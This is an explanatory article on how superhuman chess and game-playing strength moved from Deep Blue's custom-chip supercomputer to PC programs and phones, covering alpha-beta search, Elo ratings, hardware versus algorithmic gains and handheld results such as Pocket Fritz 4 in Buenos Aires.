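# How game-playing AI moved from supercomputers to phones and consumer graphics cards

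## What does it mean for playing strength to move to smaller machines?

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that filled two tall cabinets, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Today Stockfish, a free chess program that runs on a phone, plays better than any human ever has.

Deep Blue was the first computer system to win a match against a reigning chess champion under standard tournament conditions, and it could examine 200 million positions per second, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the machine. The Stockfish project now offers its chess program for Android and iOS as well as for desktop computers. In Go, beating one of the best human players took a data-centre system in 2016, but a single graphics card is now enough for superhuman play. Poker programs have also moved to smaller machines. In each game, chips became faster while programmers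 found ways to get the same quality of play from less computation. The effects of these two changes are easy to confuse, and separating them requires some understanding of how a program picks a move and what a rating measures.

### How a program picks a move

A chess player has 20 legal moves at the start of the game and usually more later on. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, puts the typical number between 30 and 40. Each move leads to a new position with its own legal replies, and these continuations form a tree of positions, which programmers call nodes. No computer can search the whole tree, so the program stops after some number of moves and applies an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking further ahead. Traditional evaluation functions count in hundredths of a pawn. Regan gives 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000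 for a queen, with corrections for factors such as an exposed king.

The program then works backwards from those scores. On White's turns it takes the highest score among the continuations, and on Black's turns it takes the lowest, because Black will pick the reply that is worst for White. This rule, called minimax, is sound but slow. With 35 moves in every position, looking eight half-moves ahead (four by each side) means examining about 2.25 trillion positions. At 200 million positions per second, a single move would take roughly three hours.

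Alpha-beta search gets the same answer from far fewer positions, because it skips lines that cannot change the choice of move. In this small tree White is to move, and higher scores favour White:

```
White to move
├── Move A
│     ├── Black's reply 1:  +4
│     └── Black's reply 2:  +7     → A is worth +4
└── Move B
      ├── Black's reply 1:  +1     → B is worth +1 at most
      ├── Black's reply 2:  skip
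      └── Black's reply 3:  skip
```

Black's better reply to A limits White to +4, so A is worth +4. Black's first reply to B limits White to +1. Black's other replies to B could lower that value but not raise it, because Black can always choose the first one. B is therefore worse than A, whatever the last two positions are worth.

In a real search, each skipped branch may contain millions of positions. The saving is greatest when the program tries the strongest moves first. Regan explains that the work then falls to about the square root of the full count, or 1.5 million positions instead of 2.25 trillion. Deep Blue used alpha-beta search, and many conventional chess programs, called engines, still do, according to Chess.com's article *Deep Blue (Chess Computer)*. Modern engines also drop moves that merely look bad, so they are not guaranteed to find the same answer as plain minimax. At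 great depth, Stockfish 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average, according to the Stockfish FAQ. Because it skips so many moves, it sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that minimax would have found.

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs, builds a tree of positions one visit at a time. Modern versions use two neural networks, or one network with two outputs. The policy network suggests promising moves, and the value network estimates who will win. Each visit starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree. At each step, the program takes the move with the highest sum of its average result from earlier visits and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves the policy network rates highly, and it shrinks as the program visits the move more often. When the program reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds the position, gets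 the value network's estimate, and uses it to update the averages of all the moves on the path. After many visits, it plays the move it has visited most.

The two methods suit different hardware. Stockfish's developers write that its evaluation takes less than a millionth of a second per position and suits an ordinary processor, while engines with large networks need a graphics card and a search that can send it many positions in one batch. Positions per second is therefore a poor way to compare the two kinds of engine, because one with a large network may evaluate far fewer positions but get more information from each.

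### What a rating measures

An Elo rating places a player on a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the two players. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, sets out the usual formula. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points makes the power of ten about 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives an expected score of 0.64. At 200 points the power is about 0.32 and the expected score 0.76. At 400 points it is exactly 0.1, and the stronger player should take 0.91 of the points. The regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, contain a table with 0.64, 0.76 and 0.92 for the same three gaps, because the table rests on a slightly different curve.

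An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the chance of winning. A player who takes 64 points from 100 games may have won 64 and lost 36, or won 28 and drawn 72. Draws also become more common as players improve. In the 7.7 million tournament games that Milvang analysed, the draw rate rose from 22% when the two players' average rating was 1800 to 40% when it was 2400. A grandmaster needs a rating of 2500, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

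Only the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. FIDE's regulations call the scale "an arbitrary one", and adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no prediction. Two groups of players share a scale only if members of one group play members of the other, and today's engines play almost exclusively against other engines. Regan writes that such games "do not connect into the human rating system".

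Games against people used to link chess engine ratings to human ratings. In 1995 the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) explained that it had set the level of its engine list through several hundred serious games between computers and people, and that such games were getting harder to arrange as the programs improved. They would now be close to useless for this purpose. Stockfish's developers point out that a human would have to score at least a handful of wins and draws against it to place it on the human scale.

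The same engine can have different ratings on two lists. In *Real engine ELO*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, De Billoëz (2026) asked why Stockfish 17.1 was rated near 3800 on a list of fast games and near 3600 on a list of slower ones. John Kominek, who measures engines as a hobby, replied that neither figure was wrong, since the lists are separate rating pools. He also described an experiment in which several versions of Stockfish played one another on small budgets of positions per move. Above about 262,000 positions, each version played only copies of itself with larger or smaller budgets. The old versions 10 and 11 rose past 4000, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off around 3600, although Kominek has no doubt that 15.1 would crush version 10 in a direct match. The weaker program got the higher rating because different versions didn't play each other at the larger budgets.

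Draws also distort rating comparisons. The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. That is a convincing victory, but the score is 58.5%, which the rating formula converts to a lead of only about 60 points. Ratings from a single engine list are good evidence of which program is better and roughly by how much, but subtracting Carlsen's 2882 from an engine's 3600 is a much less reliable way to measure the gap between them.

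### Training compute and playing compute

A game-playing program needs computation for both training and playing. Training compute is what developers use once to produce the program, for instance through self-play, in which it learns from games against itself. Playing compute is what the program uses each time it chooses a move. For general AI models, this is usually called inference compute.

Stockfish requires far more computation for training than for playing. Its developers train its neural network on graphics cards, but the finished network runs on an ordinary processor. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored with a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, a separate project with much larger networks. A phone running Stockfish doesn't repeat any of that work and only has to compute for a few seconds per move.

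A strong game-playing program running on a phone is not evidence that such programs now take little computation to train. Developers may even choose to use more computation in training to get a network that needs less in play.

### Faster chips times better algorithms

Playing strength moves to smaller machines when reaching a given level of play takes less hardware than before. Thinking time per move has to stay the same too, because a slow machine could otherwise match a faster one by thinking for longer.

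As a hypothetical example, suppose champion-level play requires searching 100 million positions per second, and a phone can search 10,000. Years later, phone chips are 100 times faster, so a phone can search 1 million. Meanwhile, programmers have improved the search algorithm and the evaluation function, and 1 million positions per second is now enough for the same level of play.

| | Old phone (10,000 per second) | New phone (1 million per second) |
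|---|---|---|
| Old program (needs 100 million per second) | 10,000 times too slow | 100 times too slow |
| New program (needs 1 million per second) | 100 times too slow | Fast enough |

Either improvement alone leaves the phone short by a factor of 100. Together they close the gap of 10,000, because the factors multiply. The fall from 100 million to 1 million is algorithmic progress, meaning that the same performance takes less computation on the same hardware. In this example the two improvements contribute equally, but in practice the split may be uneven.

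An engine's developers normally report how many Elo points a new version gains on the same machine. Converting that gain into a hardware saving requires knowing how many points a faster machine adds. SSDF found in 1995 that doubling a computer's clock speed added about 70 points. At that rate, a 140-point software gain equals two doublings, so the new version can match the old one on a machine a quarter as fast.

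The gain from doubling the speed shrinks as speed rises. In one of Kominek's tests, Stockfish 11 examined 537 million positions per move against a copy of itself with half that budget, and scored 56.4% over 648 games, a lead of about 45 Elo points. At 45 points per doubling, the same 140-point gain in software equals about three doublings, so the better software could match the old on a machine roughly a ninth as fast. A given Elo gain from software therefore saves more hardware at high speeds, where extra speed helps least. Any estimate of how much hardware an algorithm has replaced depends on the speed used in the test.

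### A fixed bar and a moving one

"As strong as a supercomputer" can mean meeting a fixed standard, such as beating the human world champion, or a moving one, such as beating the best program of the day.

The fixed bar is only approximate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out that Deep Blue's victory did not prove it was the stronger player overall. The match had only six games, and Kasparov would have won it if he had won one of the two games he lost. Regan compared the moves with a strong engine's analysis and estimated ratings of 2850 ± 190 for Deep Blue and 2585 ± 260 for Kasparov, ranges that overlap.

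AI Impacts prefers 2006 as the date of superhuman chess, 49 years after the first complete program played at about a beginner's level. That year Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish list, above the best human rating, Kasparov's 2851. But this 51-point margin comes from comparing an engine list with a human one, and the Swedish association had lowered its whole list by 100 points in 2000 because the top ratings looked too high against humans. The date could easily be off by a few years. This uncertainty doesn't matter for today's engines, which are far stronger than the best humans.

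The standard set by the strongest chess engines has kept rising. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat another engine, Reckless, with 41 wins, 23 losses and 36 draws in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which ran from January to April 2026. A phone cannot be expected to reach this standard and keep up with it, because a larger computer can run any program the phone runs and search more positions in the same time.

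The value of that advantage depends on how much stronger chess play can get. AI Impacts knew of no upper limit to performance, but Regan gives an argument for one. If a strong engine could draw half its games against any opponent, even a perfect player, it would score at least 25%. By the Elo formula, no opponent could then earn a rating more than about 190 points above it from their games. Regan thinks the ceiling may be near in chess and higher in Go, where games are longer and a very small margin can separate a win from a loss. The Stockfish developers report that top engines draw nearly all their games against each other, at least from balanced openings and with plenty of time, which fits this view. If this view is right, a phone will still be weaker than a large server at chess, but the difference will show less and less in results from ordinary starting positions.

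## Why did beating the chess champion take a supercomputer, and why did ordinary processors replace it?

In the 1980s and 1990s, the surest way to strengthen a chess program was to let it search more positions, and chips built only for that task searched fastest. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 480 of them. In 2006, a commercial program called Deep Fritz beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a PC without any such chips.

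### From Belle to Deep Thought

Chess 4.5, a program from Northwestern University, gave an early indication of how much faster hardware could improve play. It played more than 200 rating points better on a supercomputer ten times faster than its usual machine, according to *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995).

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a computer with circuits that generated moves and evaluated positions directly. By 1980 it examined 160,000 positions per second. In 1982 this $17,000 machine beat Cray Blitz, a program running on a $10 million supercomputer, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Even when Cray Blitz won the world computer championship in 1986, it searched only about 100,000 positions per second, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990).

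Thompson also had Belle play against itself at different search depths. Each extra half-move added about 200 points and took about six times as much computation. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane put this at close to 100 points per doubling of speed, though 200 points for a sixfold increase is about 77 per doubling. In Thompson's tests the gain shrank beyond eight half-moves, which suggested that more speed would soon stop improving play. Faster machines later played well above the level that Thompson's results predicted.

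The fastest of them came from Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, who put a refined version of Belle's move generator on a single chip. The chip took six months to design and another four to manufacture. It could process up to two million moves per second, ten times as many as the 64-chip array in Hitech, another Carnegie Mellon chess machine. Hsu and fellow students built their first complete machine, ChipTest, from parts worth no more than $1,000. Its successor, Deep Thought, beat Bent Larsen in 1988, the first time a computer had defeated a grandmaster in a tournament game.

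The table lists this line of machines up to Deep Blue. The 1996 figure comes from Coding Horror's *Chess*, a programmer's blog post, and the others come from the museum and the machines' designers.

| Machine | Year | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1980 | 160,000 |
| ChipTest, first version | 1986 | 50,000 |
| ChipTest | 1987 | 400,000–500,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 750,000 |
| Deep Thought, six processors | 1989 | over 2 million |
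| Deep Thought 2 | 1991–1995 | 3–5 million |
| Deep Blue | 1996 | 100 million |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 200 million |

In October 1989 Kasparov easily won both games of an exhibition match against Deep Thought. The designers, some of whom had by then moved to IBM, worked out how much faster a machine would have to be to beat him. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher, and they added 200 because he could study the machine's past games. They counted 200 points for each extra half-move of search depth, so closing the 550-point gap meant searching about three half-moves deeper. Each extra half-move would multiply the work by six, so the new machine had to be 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as fast. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions per second, so its successor would have to search roughly 150 million.

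This is a large part of why beating the champion took a supercomputer. The calculation assumed that more speed would continue to raise ratings at the same rate, which was disputed. Hans Berliner, who led the Hitech project, and his co-authors argued in 1990 that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world-championship player in the foreseeable future. Hsu and colleagues forecast the same year that a machine searching a billion positions per second would play at a level of 3400 and might beat Kasparov as soon as 1992. Regan places Deep Blue's actual strength between the two predictions.

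The first match against Kasparov, in 1996, gave Berliner's side some support. The match was tied after four games, but by then Kasparov had found Deep Blue's weaknesses, and he won the last two. Hsu (1999) concluded that speed alone was not enough. For the 1997 rematch, Deep Blue's team prioritized fitting as much chess knowledge as possible onto a revised chip over making it faster.

### Inside Deep Blue

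The 1997 machine was an IBM RS/6000 SP, a supercomputer made of 30 workstation-class processors joined by a fast network. Each processor controlled 16 chess chips, for a total of 480. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so the machine's theoretical maximum was about a billion, but its sustained speed was around 200 million. Hsu thought more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead.

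A typical search looked 12 half-moves ahead, with the work divided by depth:

```
Half-moves 1–4     one processor, in software
Half-moves 5–8     all 30 processors, in software
Half-moves 9–12    the chess chips
After that         the chess chips follow captures and some
                   checks until the position is quiet
```

Four half-moves multiply the number of positions by about a thousand. The software therefore covered two thirds of the depth but less than 1% of the positions, which left time to search some lines more deeply than others. It extended the search to about 40 half-moves in lines where one side had few sensible replies. The chips searched the remaining positions, at the bottom of the tree. The last stage, called quiescence search, stops a program from evaluating a position halfway through an exchange, when one side has taken a piece and the other is about to take it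 back.

Each chip was a complete chess machine with about 1.5 million transistors. Its move generator was an 8-by-8 grid of circuits, one for each square of the board. To find a capture, every piece of the side to move sent signals along its lines of attack, and empty squares let the signals through. The circuit selected the most valuable enemy piece that a signal had reached. Signals then travelled back from that piece to find the least valuable attacker. Taking a queen with a pawn is usually a good move, so this order gave alpha-beta search strong moves to try first.

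The grid computed every possible capture to produce one. Hsu notes that this would be unacceptable in software, where each extra calculation takes time. On the chip, all the squares worked at once, so the extra calculations added no time.

The evaluation function had a fast part and a slow part. The fast part took one clock cycle and added up the large, simple terms, such as the value of each piece on its square. The slow part took 11 cycles and scanned the board column by column for subtler features such as pinned pieces, pawn structure and king safety. If the king had not yet castled, the slow part scored three cases (castling on either side and staying in the centre) and combined them according to how easy castling would be. The slow part filled almost half the chip's core, but in a deep search only about 15% of positions needed it. The chip took about ten cycles per position on average.

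### What an ordinary computer would have needed

Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position. At that upper figure, matching Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second would require 8 trillion instructions per second. A processor that executed a billion instructions per second could process 25,000 positions per second, so matching Deep Blue would require 8,000 of them, even if they shared the work perfectly.

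The estimate is rough. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues assumed only 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position for the earlier version of the chip, which would lower the total to about half a trillion instructions per second. The revised chip was more complex, with 1.5 million transistors instead of about a million, but that can hardly explain a more than tenfold difference.

Both figures also describe the computing power needed to copy Deep Blue's calculations, rather than to play equally good chess. PC programs of the time did far less work on each position. In early 1997 a hardware bug slowed one of Hsu's test chips to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, so that it searched about as fast as the fastest commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. That implies the PC program searched 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second, using roughly 500 to 1,300 clock cycles for each.

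The slowed chip won all ten of its games against two of the top commercial programs. In 40 games, some played with several chips, Hsu's machines scored 95%. The knowledge on the chip therefore seems to have been a large advantage at equal speed. Hsu warns against treating the result as a measure of general strength, because the PC programs had serious positional weaknesses that his machines repeatedly exploited. But those weaknesses were in software, so the programmers could correct them without making a new chip.

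### PC programs catch up with the champion

By the late 1990s, PC programs could already beat world-class players in fast games. Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost to one 4.5 to 1.5 in blitz and other shortened games, according to Hsu. With regulation thinking time, Anand beat the same program 1.5 to 0.5. Even world-class players make simple mistakes when they have to hurry, so a weaker program can beat them.

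At regulation speed the main contests went as follows. The scores are from Regan's list of matches.

| Year | Human player | Machine | Hardware | Score (machine first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | Ordinary processors | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | Ordinary processors | 3–3 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | Fritz X3D | Ordinary processors | 2–2 |
| 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | Cluster with special chess hardware | 5.5–0.5 |
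| 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | PC | 4–2 |

The draws of 2002 and 2003 suggested that the best humans might hold out against computers. The statistician Jeff Sonas, quoted on Coding Horror, saw no sign that computers were about to pull ahead. He found that they were getting stronger against everyone except the top 200 players. The top 20 kept drawing their matches, and the rest of the 200 scored the same 35% to 40% as a few years before.

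In Bilbao in October 2004, Hydra, a special-purpose machine from Abu Dhabi, scored 3.5 points out of 4 against a group of top grandmasters, and the program Fritz scored the same on a laptop. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) includes a letter from the grandmaster John Nunn, who thought Fritz's result was more impressive because the laptop came from the local department store. The results show that by 2004 a laptop could outscore top grandmasters, though four games each are too few to show that Fritz and Hydra were equally strong.

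Hydra was the last major machine in the tradition of Belle and Deep Blue. It used FPGAs, chips whose circuits a designer can reconfigure after manufacture. According to ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra the execution continues*, it ran on 32 processors, each with its own FPGA chess hardware, and searched 200 million moves per second, about as many as Deep Blue. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) describes a larger cluster of 64 computers.

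Adams, then seventh in the world, drew one game against Hydra and lost five. The chess writer Mig Greengard noted that Adams had apparently not prepared specially for the match, whereas Kasparov and Kramnik had spent months studying the programs they faced. Nunn added that Adams could not have done the same, because Hydra had played few games and was a machine, so no one could give him a copy to study. Sonas adjusted for the small number of games and rated Hydra's performance at about 2850, compared with 2806 for Deep Blue in 1997. On that measure it was almost certainly the best result by a computer up to then, but not far beyond human level.

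Hydra may not have been stronger than the best software. Greengard mentions that it had lost badly to people with laptops in a tournament that let humans consult computers. In *FPGA chess*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, one member recalled that the PC program Rybka had beaten Hydra. That is only one person's memory, but it fits with the laptop's result in Bilbao.

Deep Fritz's win over Kramnik in 2006 settled the matter for most purposes, although six games are again a small sample. Regan's analysis of the moves rates Deep Fritz at 2985 ± 160 and Kramnik at 2740 ± 265, so the ranges overlap. The Swedish rating list provides better evidence, because Rybka passed Kasparov's peak rating on it that same year. The list then tested programs on a PC with a 1.2 GHz Athlon processor, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*.

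The top rating on that list climbed steadily from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress and came when the association introduced a faster test computer and a new version of Rybka together. The overall rise was smooth, so no single breakthrough carried PC programs past the champion. The matches suggest that they were roughly level with him in 2002 and 2003 and ahead by 2006.

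### Why custom chess chips disappeared

Ordinary processors replaced custom chips without becoming faster at searching chess positions. In 1999 Hsu calculated that a new design, made with existing manufacturing technology, could search about 30 million positions per second on one chip. In a test published on Coding Horror, a new home PC with an Intel Core 2 Duo, a processor launched in 2006, searched 4.45 million per second. On paper, Hsu's chip would have been almost seven times as fast. Hsu was forming a company to make such a chip for consumers and thought it could let a desktop computer beat the world champion as early as 2000.

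One handicap of custom chess chips was the time it took to design them. The first Deep Blue chip took more than three years because it contained a full evaluation function and search control as well as a move generator. Deep Thought's chip, a simple move generator, had taken six months. PC processors kept improving while the Deep Blue chip was being designed, and a chess program could use each new model as soon as it went on sale.

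A finished chip was also hard to change. Deep Blue's team had prepared for this by letting software set the weight of each positional feature, and they adjusted the weights between games in 1997. But the list of features was fixed in the chip. An external FPGA could be connected to recognise new features, but the team did not use this option in the match. The search had a similar limit. Experiments suggested that Deep Blue would play significantly better if it extended forcing lines all the way down the tree, but Hsu judged it too risky to build the full method into the chip in the time available.

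Software developers could try such ideas much more quickly. Around the start of 2004, ChessBase, the company behind Fritz, decided to give the program more chess knowledge so that it would play quiet positions with more of a plan. By October, Veselin Topalov, the world's third-ranked player, was asking "What have you done to Fritz?" after losing to it in Bilbao.

FPGAs removed much of this handicap. Donninger and Lorenz (2004) write in *The Chess Monster Hydra* that FPGAs let them avoid long chip-design cycles. Hydra's FPGA cards searched the positions near the ends of the lines, while ordinary processors handled the upper part of the tree, much as in Deep Blue. ChessBase's *What is Brutus?* (2002), about Hydra's forerunner, describes another advantage. On a PC, each new piece of chess knowledge slows the search because the processor has more instructions to execute, but on an FPGA a new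 circuit can work alongside the others without slowing them. If slow design and fixed circuits had been the only problems, Hydra should have been much stronger than PC programs.

Part of the reason it didn't is that ordinary processors had become better suited to chess. A chessboard has 64 squares, and a 64-bit processor can store one fact about every square in a single number, called a bitboard. One bitboard might mark all the white rooks and another all the squares that a particular rook can reach. Regan gives the example of a rook on b2. Suppose a piece of its own colour stands on e2. The processor can find the rook's remaining moves along that row by combining two bitboards and keeping only the squares marked 1 in both:

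```
Square                     a2 b2 c2 d2 e2 f2 g2 h2
Rook's moves, empty row     1  0  1  1  1  1  1  1
Squares before e2           1  1  1  1  0  0  0  0
Moves that remain           1  0  1  1  0  0  0  0
```

The update takes two machine cycles. Deep Blue's chip was fast because it worked on all 64 squares at once, and bitboards gave ordinary processors some of the same advantage.

Better search made a larger difference because it reduced the number of positions a program had to examine. In 2005 Fritz looked about 16 half-moves ahead, according to IEEE Spectrum, while Deep Blue's basic search reached about 12. With Deep Blue's methods, four more half-moves could have meant examining up to a thousand times as many positions. Fritz reached that depth on hardware that searched far fewer positions per second, by spending little or no time on unpromising moves. The two depths aren't strictly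 comparable, since Fritz skipped many lines that Deep Blue would have checked. Still, a program that can safely ignore most moves has much less need for a chip that examines hundreds of millions of positions.

Backers also had little reason to keep paying for special machines. After the Adams match, Greengard said that Hydra's backers had no strong incentive to spend more on making it faster when it was already beating top-ten players so heavily. A chess chip has no other use, so its backers have to fund all of its development. PC programs ran on processors whose development other computer buyers had already paid for.

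Special hardware later returned to board games as graphics processors (GPUs) and as TPUs, the Google chips used in the first superhuman Go programs. These chips carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the work in running any neural network. To change how a program evaluates positions, developers can train a new network and run it on the same chip. The same hardware can also process images, speech and text, so its makers can spread the cost of each new design over a far larger market than chess.

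## When did phones start to beat grandmasters?

A handheld computer won a match against a grandmaster in 2005, the year before Deep Fritz beat Kramnik on a PC. In 2009 a phone scored 9.5 points out of 10 to win a tournament ahead of three grandmasters. The maker of its chess engine compared the result with Garry Kasparov's peak rating. Phones probably passed the best human players a few years later.

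### Palm and Pocket PC programs

The first strong handheld programs ran on Palm and Pocket PC devices, pocket-sized organisers that smartphones later replaced. In January 2005 one of these programs, HIARCS by the English developer Mark Uniacke, played four online games on a Palm against Jan Gustafsson, whose rating of 2616 put him among the world's top 100 players. It won two and drew two, according to HIARCS's website. Each side had 30 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, and fast games favour computers. Reginald Tee, a customer who entered HIARCS in a tournament in the Philippines on a Palm LifeDrive, reported that it won against a field with two grandmasters and seven international masters.

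Handhelds were still far behind PCs. HIARCS on a 144 MHz Palm drew a 20-game match with Genius 3 on a 90 MHz Pentium, playing at 40 moves in two hours. Genius, a PC program, had knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament in 1994. HIARCS lost 13.5 to 6.5 to each of two programs running on 450 MHz PCs. The best handheld program of about 2005 was roughly level with good PC programs from a decade earlier.

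HIARCS published estimated ratings for its program on various Palm devices, using the scale of the Swedish rating list:

| Device | Processor speed | Versions 9.5–9.7 | Version 12.1 | Version 13.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zire 21 | 126 MHz | 2389 | 2489 | 2559 |
| Tungsten E2 | 200 MHz | 2491 | 2623 | 2693 |
| Tungsten T3 | 400 MHz | 2586 | 2699 | 2779 |

New software added 193 points on the Tungsten T3. Moving version 13.1 from a 200 MHz device to a 400 MHz device with more memory added 86, so the software gain was worth a little more than two doublings of speed. These are the seller's own estimates. Every device on the list gained exactly 70 or 80 points between versions 12.1 and 13.1, which suggests that the company added a fixed bonus instead of retesting each device.

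### Pocket Fritz in Buenos Aires

The best-documented handheld results come from the Mercosur Cup in Buenos Aires, one of the few tournaments that still admitted a computer. A PC program won it in 2005, according to ChessBase's *Shredder 9.0 wins the Copa Mercosur* (2005). In 2007, ChessBase's handheld program, Pocket Fritz 3, came only fourth, with 5.5 points out of 10. In the forum thread *Pocket Fritz 3*, pedrox (2008) guessed that the company had not put the program on sale because of this result. ChessBase used HIARCS 12 as its engine for the 2008 tournament.

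That version won the tournament with 8 points out of 10, winning six games and drawing four. Its opponents, three of them grandmasters, had ratings between 2387 and 2531, averaging 2451, according to the standings in *Pocket Fritz 3 Wins 'Human' Chess Tourney* on Chess.com. The article put the program's strength at about 2550 and raised the question of how long it would take a handheld to beat the best grandmasters consistently.

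In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, with the newer HIARCS 13 engine, won nine games and drew one. It ran on an HTC Touch HD, a phone with a 528 MHz ARM processor. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* gives the ratings of the ten opponents:

| Opponents | Ratings | Pocket Fritz's score |
|---|---|---|
| Three grandmasters | 2522, 2507, 2469 | 2.5 out of 3 |
| Two international masters | 2453, 2342 | 2 out of 2 |
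| Five others | 2424, 2406, 2401, 2390, 2357 | 5 out of 5 |

Diego Valerga, the grandmaster with a rating of 2507, got the draw.

ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) and HIARCS both give Pocket Fritz 4 a performance rating of 2938 for its ten games. A performance rating is the rating at which a player would be expected to get the score they actually got against the same opponents. The Chess Programming Wiki gives 2898 for the same games and links to a report in the newsletter *The Week in Chess*.

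The difference comes from the curve used to convert a score into a rating gap. The opponents' average was 2427 and the score was 95%. The usual Elo formula, solved for the gap, gives

d = 400 × log₁₀(0.95 / 0.05) = 511

and 2427 + 511 = 2938. The table in FIDE's regulations adds only 470 points for a 95% score, which gives 2897, one point from the other published figure. FIDE's table follows a bell curve, on which one-sided scores need a smaller rating gap than they do under the formula. The choice made no real difference in 2008, because the two methods agree to within a point at a score of 80%. Harvey Williamson of the HIARCS team put that year's performance at 2691 in *Pocket Fritz 4*, a forum thread, and both methods give about that number.

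### Was the 2009 phone superhuman?

The phone's 2938 rating came from ten games against opponents rated 2522 or lower. HIARCS pointed out that it was higher than Kasparov's peak of 2851, but Kasparov's rating was based on years of games against the strongest players in the world.

A near-perfect score also makes a performance rating very unstable. With the same opponents, half a point more or less would have changed it a great deal:

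| Score out of 10 | Elo formula | FIDE table |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 2728 | 2723 |
| 9 | 2809 | 2793 |
| 9.5 (actual) | 2938 | 2897 |
| 10 | No finite value | 3227 |

The formula can't give a performance rating for a perfect score, because no finite rating gap produces an expected score of 100%. For that case, FIDE's table adds 800 points to the opponents' average rating by convention. If Pocket Fritz had drawn a second game, its performance rating would have been below Kasparov's peak rating by either method.

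A player well below Kasparov's level could also have scored 9.5 with some luck. A program with a true strength of 2700 would score about 83% on average against opponents rated 2427. If it drew a quarter of its games, it would win about 70% and reach at least 9.5 points in roughly 13% of such tournaments. With a true strength of 2600, the chance falls to about 3%. The result therefore makes a strength below 2600 unlikely, but it can't distinguish 2700 from 2900.

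The 2008 result points to the lower part of that range. Over both years the program scored 17.5 out of 20, a performance rating of about 2777 by the formula, although the 2009 engine was newer and presumably stronger. HIARCS estimated version 13.1 at 2779 on a 400 MHz Palm and listed Pocket Fritz 4 at 2800 in its records of the 2009 games. According to Steve B in another forum thread, *HIARCS 12.1 for the Apple iPhone and iPod Touch*, the Swedish association had tested another top program, Rybka, on a chess computer with a 500 MHz handheld-type processor and rated it 2634.

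Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, wrote in the same thread that the Argentine results confused him. He estimated that Stockfish on a first-generation iPod Touch would be rated about 2100 in slow games against people, and asked how HIARCS could be 500 to 600 points stronger. He then ran a match between Stockfish on the iPod and Phalanx, a weaker program, on a desktop Mac. Stockfish lost 74.5 to 25.5. From that score he calculated a rating of about 2300 for Stockfish on the iPod, using an engine rating list that he thought was about 200 points too high compared with FIDE's.

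Hardware was part of the explanation. Stockfish used bitboards, which suited new PCs but made it extremely slow on the ARM chips of the time. Another member found that the iPod ran a different chess program more slowly than a 312 MHz Pocket PC did. But the engines may have been closer than Romstad assumed. Sandin, a tester for the Swedish list, reported in the thread that HIARCS had beaten Glaurung, Stockfish's predecessor, by only 13 to 7 on his handhelds. That score implies a lead of about 110 rating points, though 20 games leave a wide margin of error.

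Romstad's doubts are a good reason to distrust the 2938 figure, but they are weaker evidence against grandmaster strength, because HIARCS had shown such strength in several events against people. By 2008 or 2009, a phone or similar handheld could beat ordinary grandmasters, and its strength was probably between 2650 and 2800. The evidence doesn't show that it could have beaten the world champion.

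### Ten thousand times fewer positions than Deep Blue

The phone in Buenos Aires is usually said to have searched about 20,000 positions per second, 10,000 times fewer than Deep Blue's 200 million in 1997. The phone's figure needs checking because it traces back to a discussion on HIARCS's own forum, and neither company's tournament report gives a speed.

At 528 MHz, 20,000 positions per second means about 26,000 clock cycles per position. The PC programs that Hsu tested against in 1997 used 20 to 50 times fewer, roughly 500 to 1,300. Part of the gap exists because handheld chips did much less per cycle than PC chips. In *Pocket Fritz 3 took home 4th place*, a 2007 forum thread, one member recalled that a 200 MHz handheld had searched about 40 times fewer positions per second than a 1.2 GHz PC, although its clock was only six times slower. That accounts for a factor of about seven. To explain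 the rest, HIARCS would have had to do three to eight times as much work on each position as the 1997 programs, which is plausible because Uniacke had long relied on chess knowledge more than on fast search. The true speed may have been a few times higher, but the phone still examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue.

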